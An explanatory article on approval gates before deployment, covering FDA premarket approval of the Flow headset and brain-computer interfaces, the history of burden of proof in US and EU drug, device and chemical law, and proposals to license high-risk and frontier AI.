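# Requiring a technical demonstration before neurotechnology or AI may be deployed: how the approval gate works, who must prove what, and the precedents

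## What is a technical demonstration submission, and how does it control deployment?

A technical demonstration submission is a file of test results, design data and arguments that a developer must submit before deployment to show that a product meets a set requirement. Nobody may sell or release the product until a reviewer accepts the file. New drugs and the riskiest medical devices, including some brain implants, reach the American market this way. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have debated whether to require the same of the most capable AI models.

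"Technical demonstration submission" describes a function and is not a formal legal term. Two US examples are the "new drug application" that a drug firm files and the application for premarket approval (PMA) that the maker of a high-risk device files. The nearest academic term is "approval regulation", which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

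The approval gate has five parts: a default ban on deployment, a file the developer supplies, a standard the file must meet, a reviewer who can refuse approval, and conditions that still apply after approval.

### The five parts in one case

On 8 December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Flow FL-100, a headset that treats depression by passing a current of 2 milliamperes through the scalp. Patients wear it at home for half an hour at a time. Its Swedish maker, Flow Neuroscience, had sold it in the European Union and the United Kingdom since 2019, but still needed approval to sell it in the United States. The U.S. Code generally requires an approved application for a device in class III, the highest of three risk classes. Without one, the device counts as "adulterated" and nobody may market it, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an overview for applicants.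 The agency does not first have to find anything wrong with the device.

The developer supplies the file, which must contain full reports of every safety or effectiveness investigation that the applicant knows of or reasonably should know of. It must also cover the device's components, principles of operation, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling. Applicants must summarise their findings, "whether positive, negative or inconclusive" (FDA, *PMA Application Contents*), and list published papers that count against them. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), Flow's evidence covered electrical safety, skin contact, software and cybersecurity, and included a trial with 174 people. Some of them received a sham treatment, in which the current came on only briefly at the start and end of each session.

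The standard is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective under the conditions of use in its labelling. The FDA therefore had to decide only whether Flow's headset was safe and effective for adults with moderate to severe depression that had not proved resistant to medication.

The reviewer must be able to refuse. The FDA has to deny an application if "there is a lack of a showing of reasonable assurance", which places the burden of proof on the maker and makes weak evidence sufficient grounds for denial. The agency can also stop the process at the start by declining to file an application that lacks items on its administrative checklist. However, reviewers do not demand certainty. Flow filed in September 2023, amended its application seven times and waited 26 months. The FDA approved the headset while recording "a moderate level of uncertainty of benefit". Its reasons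 for uncertainty included unblinding (participants knowing or guessing which treatment they had) and conflicting results in the published literature.

Conditions continue after approval. The FDA's (2025) approval order restricts the headset to prescription use and requires Flow to report its unit sales every year, so that the agency can compare the number of injuries with the number of devices. Flow must report within 30 days any death or serious injury that the headset may have caused. It must also go back to the agency before changing anything that affects safety or effectiveness. The FDA can withdraw the approval if Flow breaks a condition.

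Carpenter and Ezell emphasize the combination of compulsory testing and a veto. The regulator bases its decision on the test results, and its power to refuse approval influences how firms test. Since the regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, firms run more tests than they otherwise would, and a firm with other products in development has good reason to stay in the regulator's favour. The regulator therefore exerts much of its control over deployment long before it decides, when the firm chooses its experiments.

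### Stricter and lighter gates

Approval is the strictest of several ways to control a product's deployment. The table orders them by who can stop the product and when. The order is rough, since a demanding private certifier may ask for more evidence than a lenient agency.

| Gate | Who acts first | Who may say no | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer tests the product and files the evidence | The regulator, before sale | Flow's headset in the United States |
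| Clearance by comparison | The maker files a comparison with a product already legally on sale | The regulator, before sale, if it does not find the two equivalent | An electrode for use inside the brain (United States, 2022) |
| Third-party certification | The maker applies to an outside body that the state has designated | The outside body, before sale | Higher-risk medical devices in the EU and the UK |
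| Maker's own declaration | The maker checks its product against the rules and signs | Nobody outside the firm before sale; authorities can step in later | Hiring tools under the EU's AI Act |
| Notification | The developer informs the authority or sends it test results | Nobody, on the strength of the notice alone | US Executive Order 14110, since revoked |
| Voluntary testing | The developer, if it chooses | Only the developer | Company commitments on AI testing in 2023 |
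| Liability after harm | The injured person sues | A court, usually after the harm | A claim for injury from a faulty product |

In clearance by comparison, the maker shows that its device is similar to one already on the market, which replaces most of the new evidence it would otherwise need. The FDA (2022) told NeuroOne Medical Technologies that its depth electrode, a thin probe that surgeons place inside the brain, was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market, and added, "You may, therefore, market the device". This route is officially called premarket notification, or 510(k), according to Penn State's comparison of the two American routes. The name is misleading because the maker has to wait for the agency's answer, which is a clearance in the table's terms.

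Approval, clearance and third-party certification all have the five parts, but their reviewers and standards differ. A maker that signs its own declaration may compile as much evidence, but no outsider can reject the product before sale. Notification informs the authority without giving it power to stop a release. For instance, Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the US government, but it did not require approval. Voluntary testing does not guarantee that the authority will receive even that information. The US and UK governments both published voluntary commitments for model developers in 2023, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

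In many industries, a product can face approval requirements, liability and reporting duties at once, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, so an argument for one is not by itself an argument against the others.

### The products

Neurotechnology means devices, implanted or worn, that record or alter activity in the nervous system. *Neurotechnology Regulation* (2022), a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the British government, treats recording and altering differently because a device that delivers energy to neural tissue raises safety questions whatever its seller calls it. Flow's headset and implanted deep brain stimulators both alter activity.

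A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a computer or machine. In March 2026, China's medical products regulator approved the sale of NEO, a coin-sized BCI implant for people who cannot grasp because of spinal injuries. According to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, it sits outside the membrane that covers the brain, picks up signals there and drives an air-powered glove that closes the patient's hand. The American company Neuralink instead threads its electrodes into the brain tissue. In November 2026 it announced FDA permission for a pivotal trial, the main clinical study meant to supply evidence for an approval decision. This permission is not approval of the implant, as Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and success in the trial would not automatically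 lead to approval.

Consumer electroencephalography (EEG) headsets record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Companies sell them for uses such as meditation and games. The Regulatory Horizons Council recommended leaving non-medical wearables that only record to general law on product safety, privacy and consumer protection.

A hiring tool that sorts applications or scores candidates is a high-risk AI system. The EU's AI Act uses that label for systems in areas such as employment, where a mistake can damage someone's safety or rights, and it requires an assessment before deployment. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a leading example in 2023 and is far behind today. Carpenter and Ezell add that these models usually cost a great deal to develop, have capabilities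 that people can misuse, and pose risks to society as a whole. Other firms build products on these models, so a fault in one model can spread to all the products that use it.

### What brain devices and AI have in common

A BCI already depends on the kind of software that AI regulators worry about. Its electrodes record only electrical signals, and a decoder, now often a machine-learning model, must infer from them that the patient wants to close a hand. In People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, the neuroscientist Muming Poo lists faster decoding algorithms among the advances that have brought implants out of the laboratory. Reviewing such an implant therefore means reviewing the decoder as well as the surgery and the hardware.

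Both kinds of product also change after release, but a file describes a product at one moment. American device law therefore requires makers to supplement the file when a change affects safety or effectiveness. Makers may introduce a few labelling and quality-control changes before the FDA has approved them, but the FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* does not allow this for software. Under a newer option, the agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA did something similar in August 2026 for Paradromics, whose BCI is still under investigation. The company may now connect patients' own laptops, tablets and phones by following an agreed testing process, without asking the FDA again for each device, according to HospiMedica's *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (2026). AI developers also revise their models, and their customers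 adapt them further, so the Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to document planned and foreseeable modifications in the first risk assessment.

Harm is also hard to measure before sale. Drug reviewers usually know where to look. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which has established measurements and well-understood statistics. Nobody has a comparable test for the loss of mental privacy when a headset's maker stores years of brain recordings, or for a patient's doubt about whether a choice was their own or the stimulator's. The chance that someone will use a model to plan an attack is no easier to estimate. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute judged risk modelling for general-purpose models to be "poor or non-existent".

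The institute also points out that the comparison is limited because medical devices have a narrow purpose and reviewers assess them for it. The FDA could ask whether Flow's headset was safe for the patients named on its label, but the label for a general-purpose model would have to cover almost anything a person can ask a computer to do.

### A working product and a safe one

On 20 March 2024 Neuralink broadcast a nine-minute video in which its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, played chess on a computer by thought. Popular Science's *Neuralink shows first human patient using brain implant to play online chess* noted that the company had until then offered no public evidence of the operation's results. The video was good evidence that the implant worked, though Arbaugh cautioned that they had "run into some issues" (Brown 2024, *First patient with Elon Musk's brain-chip can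 play chess by thinking*). On 8 May the company disclosed a problem that viewers could not have detected from the video. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reported that a number of the implant's threads had pulled back from the brain in the weeks after the January surgery, which reduced the number of effective electrodes.

A live demonstration shows that a product can do something once, in conditions its maker chose, and it can come very early. The first British recipient of Neuralink's implant controlled a computer within hours of the operation, yet the study's purpose is to evaluate the implant's safety and functionality, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

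A documented demonstration of safety has to account for the cases that went badly. An applicant for premarket approval must submit the individual record of every trial participant who died or dropped out, but a sample of the device only if the FDA asks for one. Demonstrating safety also takes more patients than demonstrating performance. Qazinform reported 36 procedures with NEO at the time of its approval, and every patient's grasp had improved to some degree, which is strong evidence that the system can help. But if a particular complication had occurred in none of the 36, its true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, because a complication with that rate would be absent from a group of 36 patients about one time in twenty.

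A frontier model's good performance in a demonstration can itself be a sign of risk. If the model finds a serious flaw in a program, an attacker could use the same skill. The developer's submission then has to cover who can use that skill, what the safeguards block, and how the model behaves in situations the demonstration didn't include.

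## Who must prove what, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive?

Few applications for approval remove every doubt. The FDA approved Flow's headset while still moderately uncertain about its benefit, and a stricter rule would have led it to refuse on the same evidence. Legislatures deal with this doubt by assigning a burden of proof, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The term "burden of proof" covers four rules, each of which a legislature can set separately.

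One rule determines who must produce the evidence, which means running the trial, paying for it and handing over the results. Another determines who must persuade the reviewer, and therefore who loses if the reviewer has read everything and still cannot tell whether the product is safe. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. The default rule determines whether the product goes on sale or stays blocked if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline.

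These rules can favor different sides. A regulator may be able to order a firm to run a study, but still have to prove from the results that the product is dangerous. A maker may have to persuade the regulator, but be allowed to sell its product automatically if the reviewer runs out of time, as American drug makers were for 24 years.

### Drugs and devices in the United States

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could act against a bad medicine only after it reached the market, and they had to prove their case, which could be very hard. In 1912 Congress banned false healing claims on labels, but officials had to prove both that a claim was false and that the seller intended to deceive, as Lehnhard (1973) explains in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. In 1937 a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison,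 and 107 people died. No law had required the company to test the mixture first.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers of new drugs to file reports of their safety tests before selling the drugs. The government had to refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or left the drug's safety in doubt, so the maker had the burden of proving safety. But if the government did not act in time, the maker could sell the drug. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed the date, which it could do only until the 180th day. Firms had filed 13,000 new drug applications under these deadlines by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

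A reviewer who needed more time could reply that the review period had never started because the application was incomplete. In April 1954 Marko Durovic applied to sell Krebiozen, a supposed cancer treatment, and forty days later the government answered that his application was incomplete and could not be filed. He later argued that it had taken effect automatically when the review period ran out. In *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), the Seventh Circuit ruled that the period had never begun, because an incomplete application did not count as filed. The FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative, off the market in a similar way. Its reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and the maker had to start again each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe deformities in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy.

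Under the U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962*, nobody may sell a new drug unless an approval is in effect. The government has 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, but a missed deadline no longer allows the drug to be sold.

Until 1962, as Lehnhard puts it, the maker had to prove that a drug was safe, while the government had to prove that it did not work. The amendments required the maker to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug would do what its label claimed. Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. The rule is strict about the kind of evidence, since testimonials and doctors' impressions no longer suffice, but it requires much less than certainty.

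A drug's maker now bears the burden of proof even after approval. Under the 1938 law, the FDA could remove a new drug only by proving it unsafe. Since 1962 it has been able to withdraw an approval if new evidence means that the drug is no longer "shown to be safe" or that its effectiveness lacks substantial support. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973, a firm selling products made with citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to show that the products were ineffective.

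In 1973, Lehnhard still described device regulation as limited largely to labels and directions for use. After the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. These created the three risk classes and the premarket approval process that Flow later went through. The FDA has 180 days to decide, but here too a product stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the deadline passes. Flow therefore received no default approval during its 26-month wait, and the company lost sales while some patients went without the treatment.

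All three reforms spared at least some products already on sale. Old drugs could stay on the market after 1938 unless the FDA proved them dangerous, and class III devices sold before May 1976 could stay until the agency formally called for approval applications. As a result, two similar devices could face opposite burdens of proof for years because one was older.

The safety standard can matter more than who bears the burden of proof, because makers can accept the burden if evidence can meet the standard. The 1938 law allowed only "harmless" coal-tar dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics, and the FDA took this to mean harmless in any amount. The Supreme Court agreed in 1958. The agency then struck 14 lipstick dyes off its list, although many people considered them safe in the amounts used in lipstick. In 1960 Congress required the makers of all colour additives to prove them safe, where previously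 the government had to prove them dangerous, but it also relaxed the standard to safety for the intended use. Lehnhard reports that the industry had asked for a law that allowed safe doses.

### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the government. It let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without testing. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA could order a manufacturer to test a chemical only after finding that it might be dangerous or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment, and without test results it often lacked the evidence to justify the order. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer,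 largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and submit whatever safety data it had. Congress did not require a minimum set of tests, so a firm that had done no testing could submit a notice without test data. If the agency did not act in time, production could begin.

Congress reformed the law in 2016 and removed the least-burdensome rule. The EPA must now reach a finding on every new chemical before production starts, and it has to restrict the chemical if the information is insufficient. It can also order tests without first finding a risk. But for chemicals already on the market, the agency itself still has to establish unreasonable risk.

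The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, requires firms to produce evidence about nearly every substance they sell in quantity, but to prove their case for only a small share of them. Under an article entitled "No data, no market", anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with a file of safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only that the file is complete, and the firm may go ahead if it hears no objection within three weeks. If authorities later want to restrict the substance, they generally have to show an unacceptable risk. A firm must make its own case for authorisation only if the substance is on a list of especially hazardous ones, such as certain carcinogens.

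| Law | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | If the reviewer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US new drugs, 1938 | Maker | Maker on safety, government on effectiveness | Drug goes on sale |
| US new drugs, since 1962 | Maker | Maker | Drug stays blocked |
| US class III devices, since 1976 | Maker | Maker | Device stays blocked |
| US new chemicals, 1976 | Maker, but only the data it has | Government | Production can start |
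| US new chemicals, since 2016 | Maker, and the EPA can order more | Maker, since the EPA must restrict the chemical | Chemical stays blocked |
| EU chemicals, ordinary registration | Maker or importer | Government, if it wants a restriction | Production or import can start |

### How much doubt to accept

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the chance that a product is unsafe, *L* the loss if the reviewer approves an unsafe product, and *B* the benefit the public loses if the reviewer refuses a safe one. Approval carries an expected loss of *pL*, and refusal an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Approval is the better choice when *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

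*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose approving an unsafe product does nine times as much damage as refusing a safe one, so that *B* = 1 and *L* = 9. The threshold is then 1/10, so the reviewer should approve only if the product has less than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe.

If 300 of 1,000 products are unsafe, the reviewer should refuse them all without further evidence. A test that wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe products would pass 630 of the 700 safe ones. If it catches 80 per cent of the unsafe products, 60 of those 300 also pass. About 8.7 per cent of the 690 products that pass are then unsafe, and the reviewer should approve those 690. If the test catches only half of the unsafe products, 150 of them pass. About 19 per cent of the products that pass are then unsafe, and the reviewer should refuse even those that pass.

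The test has to catch about 77 per cent of unsafe products before a pass justifies approval. A developer therefore has to show how reliably its test catches unsafe products, as well as how its own product scored. The required detection rate rises steeply as the loss grows relative to the benefit. If the loss were 999 times the benefit, the threshold would be one in a thousand and the test would have to catch about 99.8 per cent of unsafe products.

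Repeating a weak test can help. If each product had to pass the 50 per cent test three times, only about 7 per cent of those approved would be unsafe, though the process would also reject more than a quarter of the safe ones. This works only if the test's errors are independent. If the test cannot detect a particular danger, a product with that danger will pass every time. Carpenter and Ezell give an example from finance. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices, so repeating the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

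The formula also helps explain why the seller should not decide alone. A firm that expects to pay for only a ninth of the damage will treat *L* as 1, which raises its threshold to 50 per cent, so it would release the product above without a test. A regulator can err in the opposite direction. If it counts only a quarter of the benefit that a refusal destroys, its threshold falls from 10 per cent to under 3, and it will reject products that would make the public better off.

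If everyone agreed on *p*, *B* and *L*, the law would hardly need a burden of proof, because the reviewer could compare two numbers. The burden matters most when nobody can estimate *p*. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the harms of frontier AI, and add that nobody may have imagined some of them. The law must then treat an unfamiliar product as either dangerous or safe until someone shows otherwise.

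### What a clean record proves

Evidence of safety often consists of trials in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with seeing no failures, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For small rates, this is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

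After 30 patients without a particular complication, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent. The same calculation gives the 8 per cent limit for NEO's 36 procedures. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a single failure. One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million trials.

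Trials also have to resemble real use. By 1962 American doctors had given thalidomide to 3,879 women of childbearing age, according to an FDA survey that Lehnhard cites, and nine of them had given birth to a malformed child. That is about one in 430, but the rate among those at risk was much higher, because the drug endangers a child only if the mother takes it while pregnant, and most women in a group like this would not have been pregnant. Similarly, following a hundred implant patients for one year provides no evidence about what happens to the electrodes in year five.

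### The case for putting the burden on developers

The developer usually knows the most about its product because it chose the design, ran the early versions and saw what went wrong. A regulator has to ask for that information. A rule that makes the state prove danger also rewards firms for not testing. Under American chemicals law before 2016, a firm that ran no tests gave the EPA no evidence to use against it. Under an approval gate, the same firm could not sell its product until it produced evidence.

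This second argument holds even if the developer doesn't yet know the answer. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, sees a parallel in today's opaque AI systems. It also wants developers to produce evidence that their systems work. Such evidence is useful in applying the formula because a reviewer who has only the seller's word for *B* cannot set a sensible threshold.

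AI Now argues that a regulator has the most leverage just before a product enters the market, because the firm badly wants approval that only the regulator can give. Afterwards, the main threat is a penalty, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business.

The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AI systems in fields such as employment, education and policing. Under their scheme, such a system would be unlawful until its provider obtained a licence from a public authority. The provider would have to show that the system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability, and the authority would publish the justification or a summary of it. For example, the maker of a hiring tool would have to show before the first sale that the tool did not discriminate.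 At present, the first person to suspect discrimination may well be a rejected applicant with no access to the software.

A licence would cover particular uses. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which machine learning identified people likely to have Parkinson's disease from tiny tremors in their computer mouse movements. They would license a health-care provider to use this for early diagnosis, but would forbid a company to use it to discriminate against the people identified.

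Malgieri and Pasquale also describe a problem with acting late. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against two chatbots, Replika and ChatGPT, after many people had begun to use them, and some users were distressed to lose them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but it had to choose between leaving an unlawful system running and harming people who had come to depend on it. An earlier decision would have avoided that choice.

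Malgieri and Pasquale changed their position on small firms between two versions of their work. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices and reaching smaller firms "only gradually (if at all)". In the 2023 article, they still propose starting with large companies, perhaps once a system affects over a million people, but warn that a start-up's software for scoring students could be just as dangerous. They therefore suggest lighter duties for small firms but no outright exemption.

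### The case for putting it on the state

Many people first object that nobody can prove a product harmless. The rule of three supports this objection, since no finite number of trials can rule out every failure rate above zero. A law that literally required AI developers to prove that a model could never cause harm would amount to a ban. Officials might avoid a ban by accepting something easier, such as thousands of pages of paperwork or proof that a model never uses a particular insult, but neither would make anyone much safer.

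This is a good argument against an absolute standard, and the history of coal-tar dyes supports it. It is weaker against putting the burden on developers, because the standards for drugs and devices do not require proof of harmlessness. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would need similar limits, because every hiring tool makes some mistakes. "Accuracy" therefore has to mean an error rate that somebody has chosen and can defend.

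A more serious objection is that regulators may undervalue the benefits lost when they refuse a good product. If an approved product injures someone, the victim can be identified and can sue, and the regulator faces an inquiry. The people a refused product would have helped usually never learn of it. Officials who want to keep their jobs may therefore count *L* in full and *B* only in part, which lowers their threshold as described above. Putting the burden on the developer makes this bias more harmful, since the regulator can refuse without proving anything.

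Opponents of AI licensing extend the point to whole industries. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call an approval regime for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute favours a gate that shifts the burden to developers, but it too warns that compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large existing companies. Another objection is that, as a matter of principle, people in a free society may generally do what the law does not forbid. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that treating the use of AI as a privilege "may seem jarring to American ears".

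The arguments on each side apply to different parts of the burden of proof. Developers hold the information and will look for more if a sale depends on it, which is a strong reason to make them produce the evidence. Even someone who wants the state to bear the burden of persuasion could accept this, and REACH largely works this way. But this reason does not settle who should lose when a complete and honest file still leaves the reviewer in doubt.

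That choice should depend on which mistake is easier to correct. A regulator can later approve a product it refused, although some people will have gone without it in the meantime. A surgeon may not be able to remove an implant without further risk to the patient, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies. In such cases the developer should have to persuade the regulator, and the product should stay blocked if the regulator does not respond. The vendor of a hiring tool that runs on its own servers can switch it off quickly, so there is a stronger case for letting the state object after deployment, but the people the tool wrongly rejected will already have missed out on the job.

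## How does a brain implant get approved for sale?

A company that wants to sell a brain implant in the United States must apply to the FDA twice, first to test the device on people and then to sell it. A trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, though a hospital ethics committee must also approve it. A high-risk device, however, can't be sold until the FDA approves it. The stricter rule for sales is reasonable because a trial exposes a few closely watched volunteers, while sales could expose thousands of people.

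### Before the first patient

The route to market depends on the device's risk class. The FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* lists clips for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in class II, for moderate risk, and deep brain stimulators in class III. A new type of device starts in class III automatically, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The United States has not approved any implant that stays in the brain for years and lets a paralysed person control a computer, so the maker of one has to plan for premarket approval.

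The maker can start talking to the FDA long before it applies for anything. In a "pre-submission", it describes its planned tests and asks whether the FDA would accept the results. It can also apply for Breakthrough Device designation, for devices that treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. As Dhawan explains in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (2026), a designated device moves up the review queue and its maker gets senior reviewers and more frequent meetings, but the evidence requirements stay the same. The meetings can reveal a badly designed trial months before the FDA would have rejected its results.

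The FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) lists what the agency expects to see for implants that restore movement or sensation to these patients. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another method if it satisfies the law. But the maker has to justify that choice, so most of the list works as default requirements.

| What the maker should show | Examples of the evidence |
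|---|---|
| The materials do not harm the body | Twelve kinds of biological evidence for an electrode in permanent contact with the brain, including damage to nerves, damage to genes and cancer |
| The device is electrically safe | Leakage current, which the maker measures after soaking the parts and before they dry |
| The electrodes and wires last | Artificial ageing of electrodes, and repeated bending and pulling of wires |
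| The software works | A full description of the algorithms, performance tests, and an analysis of hazards from later updates |
| The connections are secure and reliable | Cybersecurity documents, and tests of the wireless link near other radio devices |
| People can use it at home | Training for patients and carers, and an assessment of whether a carer can start the system and look after it |

The FDA added a notice in 2023 that implanted BCIs should generally meet the "Enhanced" level of software documentation, the more demanding of its two levels. If the software controls a wheelchair, for example, a decoding error could drive the patient into a road.

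Engineers test how long an electrode lasts by keeping it in a fluid that imitates conditions in the body and aging it artificially, usually with heat. They measure how well it still conducts, or look for cracks and corrosion under an electron microscope. Heat speeds up many chemical reactions, so weeks in the bath can simulate a much longer time in a patient, if the electrode decays the same way as it would at body temperature. The bath cannot reproduce the movement of a living brain or the scar tissue that can form around an implant.

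Animal studies cover some of what the bath test does not. Surgeons implant the finished device, preferably with the tools they will use on patients, and researchers record from it at intervals to see whether the signal fades. An independent veterinary pathologist, who does not know which group each sample came from, then measures dead tissue and looks for signs of injury. Tissue from the untouched side of the same animal's brain can serve as the comparison. The researchers also inspect the removed device under a microscope for damage. The FDA warns, however, that animal studies may not predict how an implant will perform in people over the long term.

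A BCI can also fail even if each part has passed its own tests. One company may make the electrodes, another the decoder and a third the robotic arm, and new risks can arise when the parts work together. The FDA therefore intends to evaluate the whole system. A maker that cannot test the whole system has to explain why it can't and how it would trace a malfunction to the part that caused it.

The maker submits all this, with a trial plan and a consent form, in its application for an investigational device exemption (IDE), the permission to test an unapproved device on people. The FDA generally approves the study if the potential benefits justify the risks and the maker has minimised the risks that remain. This standard is much lower than the one for sale, because the maker does not yet have to show that the device works.

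### Two kinds of trial

The first trial is often an early feasibility study, in which a handful of people try a device whose design may still change. Synchron, an American company whose electrodes reach the brain through a blood vessel, completed one with six patients over twelve months, according to Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*. The FDA relaxes several requirements at this stage. It may accept animal tests on something other than the final device, and the company doesn't yet have to prove that ordinary users can operate the system without dangerous mistakes. The company can also use the study to work out how to measure success.

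These studies can continue for many years without leading to a product. BrainGate, a consortium of American universities and hospitals, has tested BCIs under an IDE since 2009. Its participants have typed, moved cursors and produced speech through a computer. A research group can publish results like these without assembling the file that regulators require before a device can be sold.

Before a pivotal trial begins, the company must state what questions the trial will address, what result will count as success and how it will analyse the data. It must then keep to that plan. The trial does not always need a control group. The company may instead compare the results with a performance goal, a minimum score that it has to justify to the FDA.

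The FDA recommends following patients for at least a year because little is known about how implanted electrodes perform over longer periods. It also wants companies to study the device in patients' homes, where the family's other wireless devices may interfere and there may be no engineer to restart the decoder.

The choice of trial patients affects what the company can later claim. The guidance suggests that companies consider excluding people who have a history of seizures, have another active implant such as a pacemaker, or depend on a ventilator. These exclusions protect volunteers and make the results easier to interpret. But amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, eventually weakens the muscles used for breathing. A trial that followed the suggestion strictly would leave out some of the people with the most to gain, and the company would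 have little evidence about them when it applied for approval. The FDA allows companies to propose different criteria if they give a clinical reason.

### The application and the decision

After the pivotal trial, the company applies for premarket approval (PMA). The law requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective, and FDA regulations define what that means for each. Safety is reasonably assured when the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, provided that it comes with adequate directions and warnings. Effectiveness is reasonably assured when the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

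Safety is therefore relative to benefit. A risk of bleeding in the brain could be acceptable for someone who cannot speak or move, and unacceptable for someone who has lost one hand. The FDA makes a similar comparison between quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) and the amputation of a single limb, and encourages companies to study which risks patients would accept. Such a study gives reviewers evidence about the benefit lost by refusing a good device (*B* in the formula for the standard of proof). Without that evidence, they have to guess how much an hour of independent computer use is worth to someone who cannot use a computer alone.

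Evidence of both safety and effectiveness must be "valid scientific evidence". For devices, this includes well-controlled trials, partially controlled studies, trials without a matched control group, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, unsupported opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate, so a company could not win approval with a video of a patient playing chess. The list is still more permissive than the rule for drugs, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations. One reason is that a drug company can give half its volunteers an identical-looking pill, while a sham brain operation carries risks of its own.

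Once the FDA accepts the application for review, specialists in fields such as neurosurgery, statistics, materials and software examine it and send the company questions. For a new kind of device, the agency may also ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and advise on approval, though it need not follow their advice. Waiting for answers and reading major amendments can push a review far past the nominal 180 days, as happened with Flow, whose review took 26 months.

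Inspectors also visit the factory. The trial tested perhaps a few dozen carefully assembled devices, and its results apply to later devices only if the company can make them to the same specification. The inspectors check how the company controls its suppliers, tests finished units and investigates defects, and the FDA can refuse approval because of problems at the factory alone. It may also inspect the hospitals that ran the trial, to compare their records with the data in the company's application.

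After its review, the agency can approve the device (usually with conditions), tell the company what is still missing, or refuse approval. A US government commission on biotechnology estimated in September 2026 that reviewing a new type of brain implant could take 12 to 18 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026).

### Lighter routes for narrower claims

A company can avoid premarket approval by using the 510(k) route, which clears a new device by comparing it with one already on sale. NeuroOne's electrode was cleared this way. The new device must have the same intended use as the existing one. It may use different technology only if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and the company shows with data that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough, and many applicants submit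 no clinical trial.

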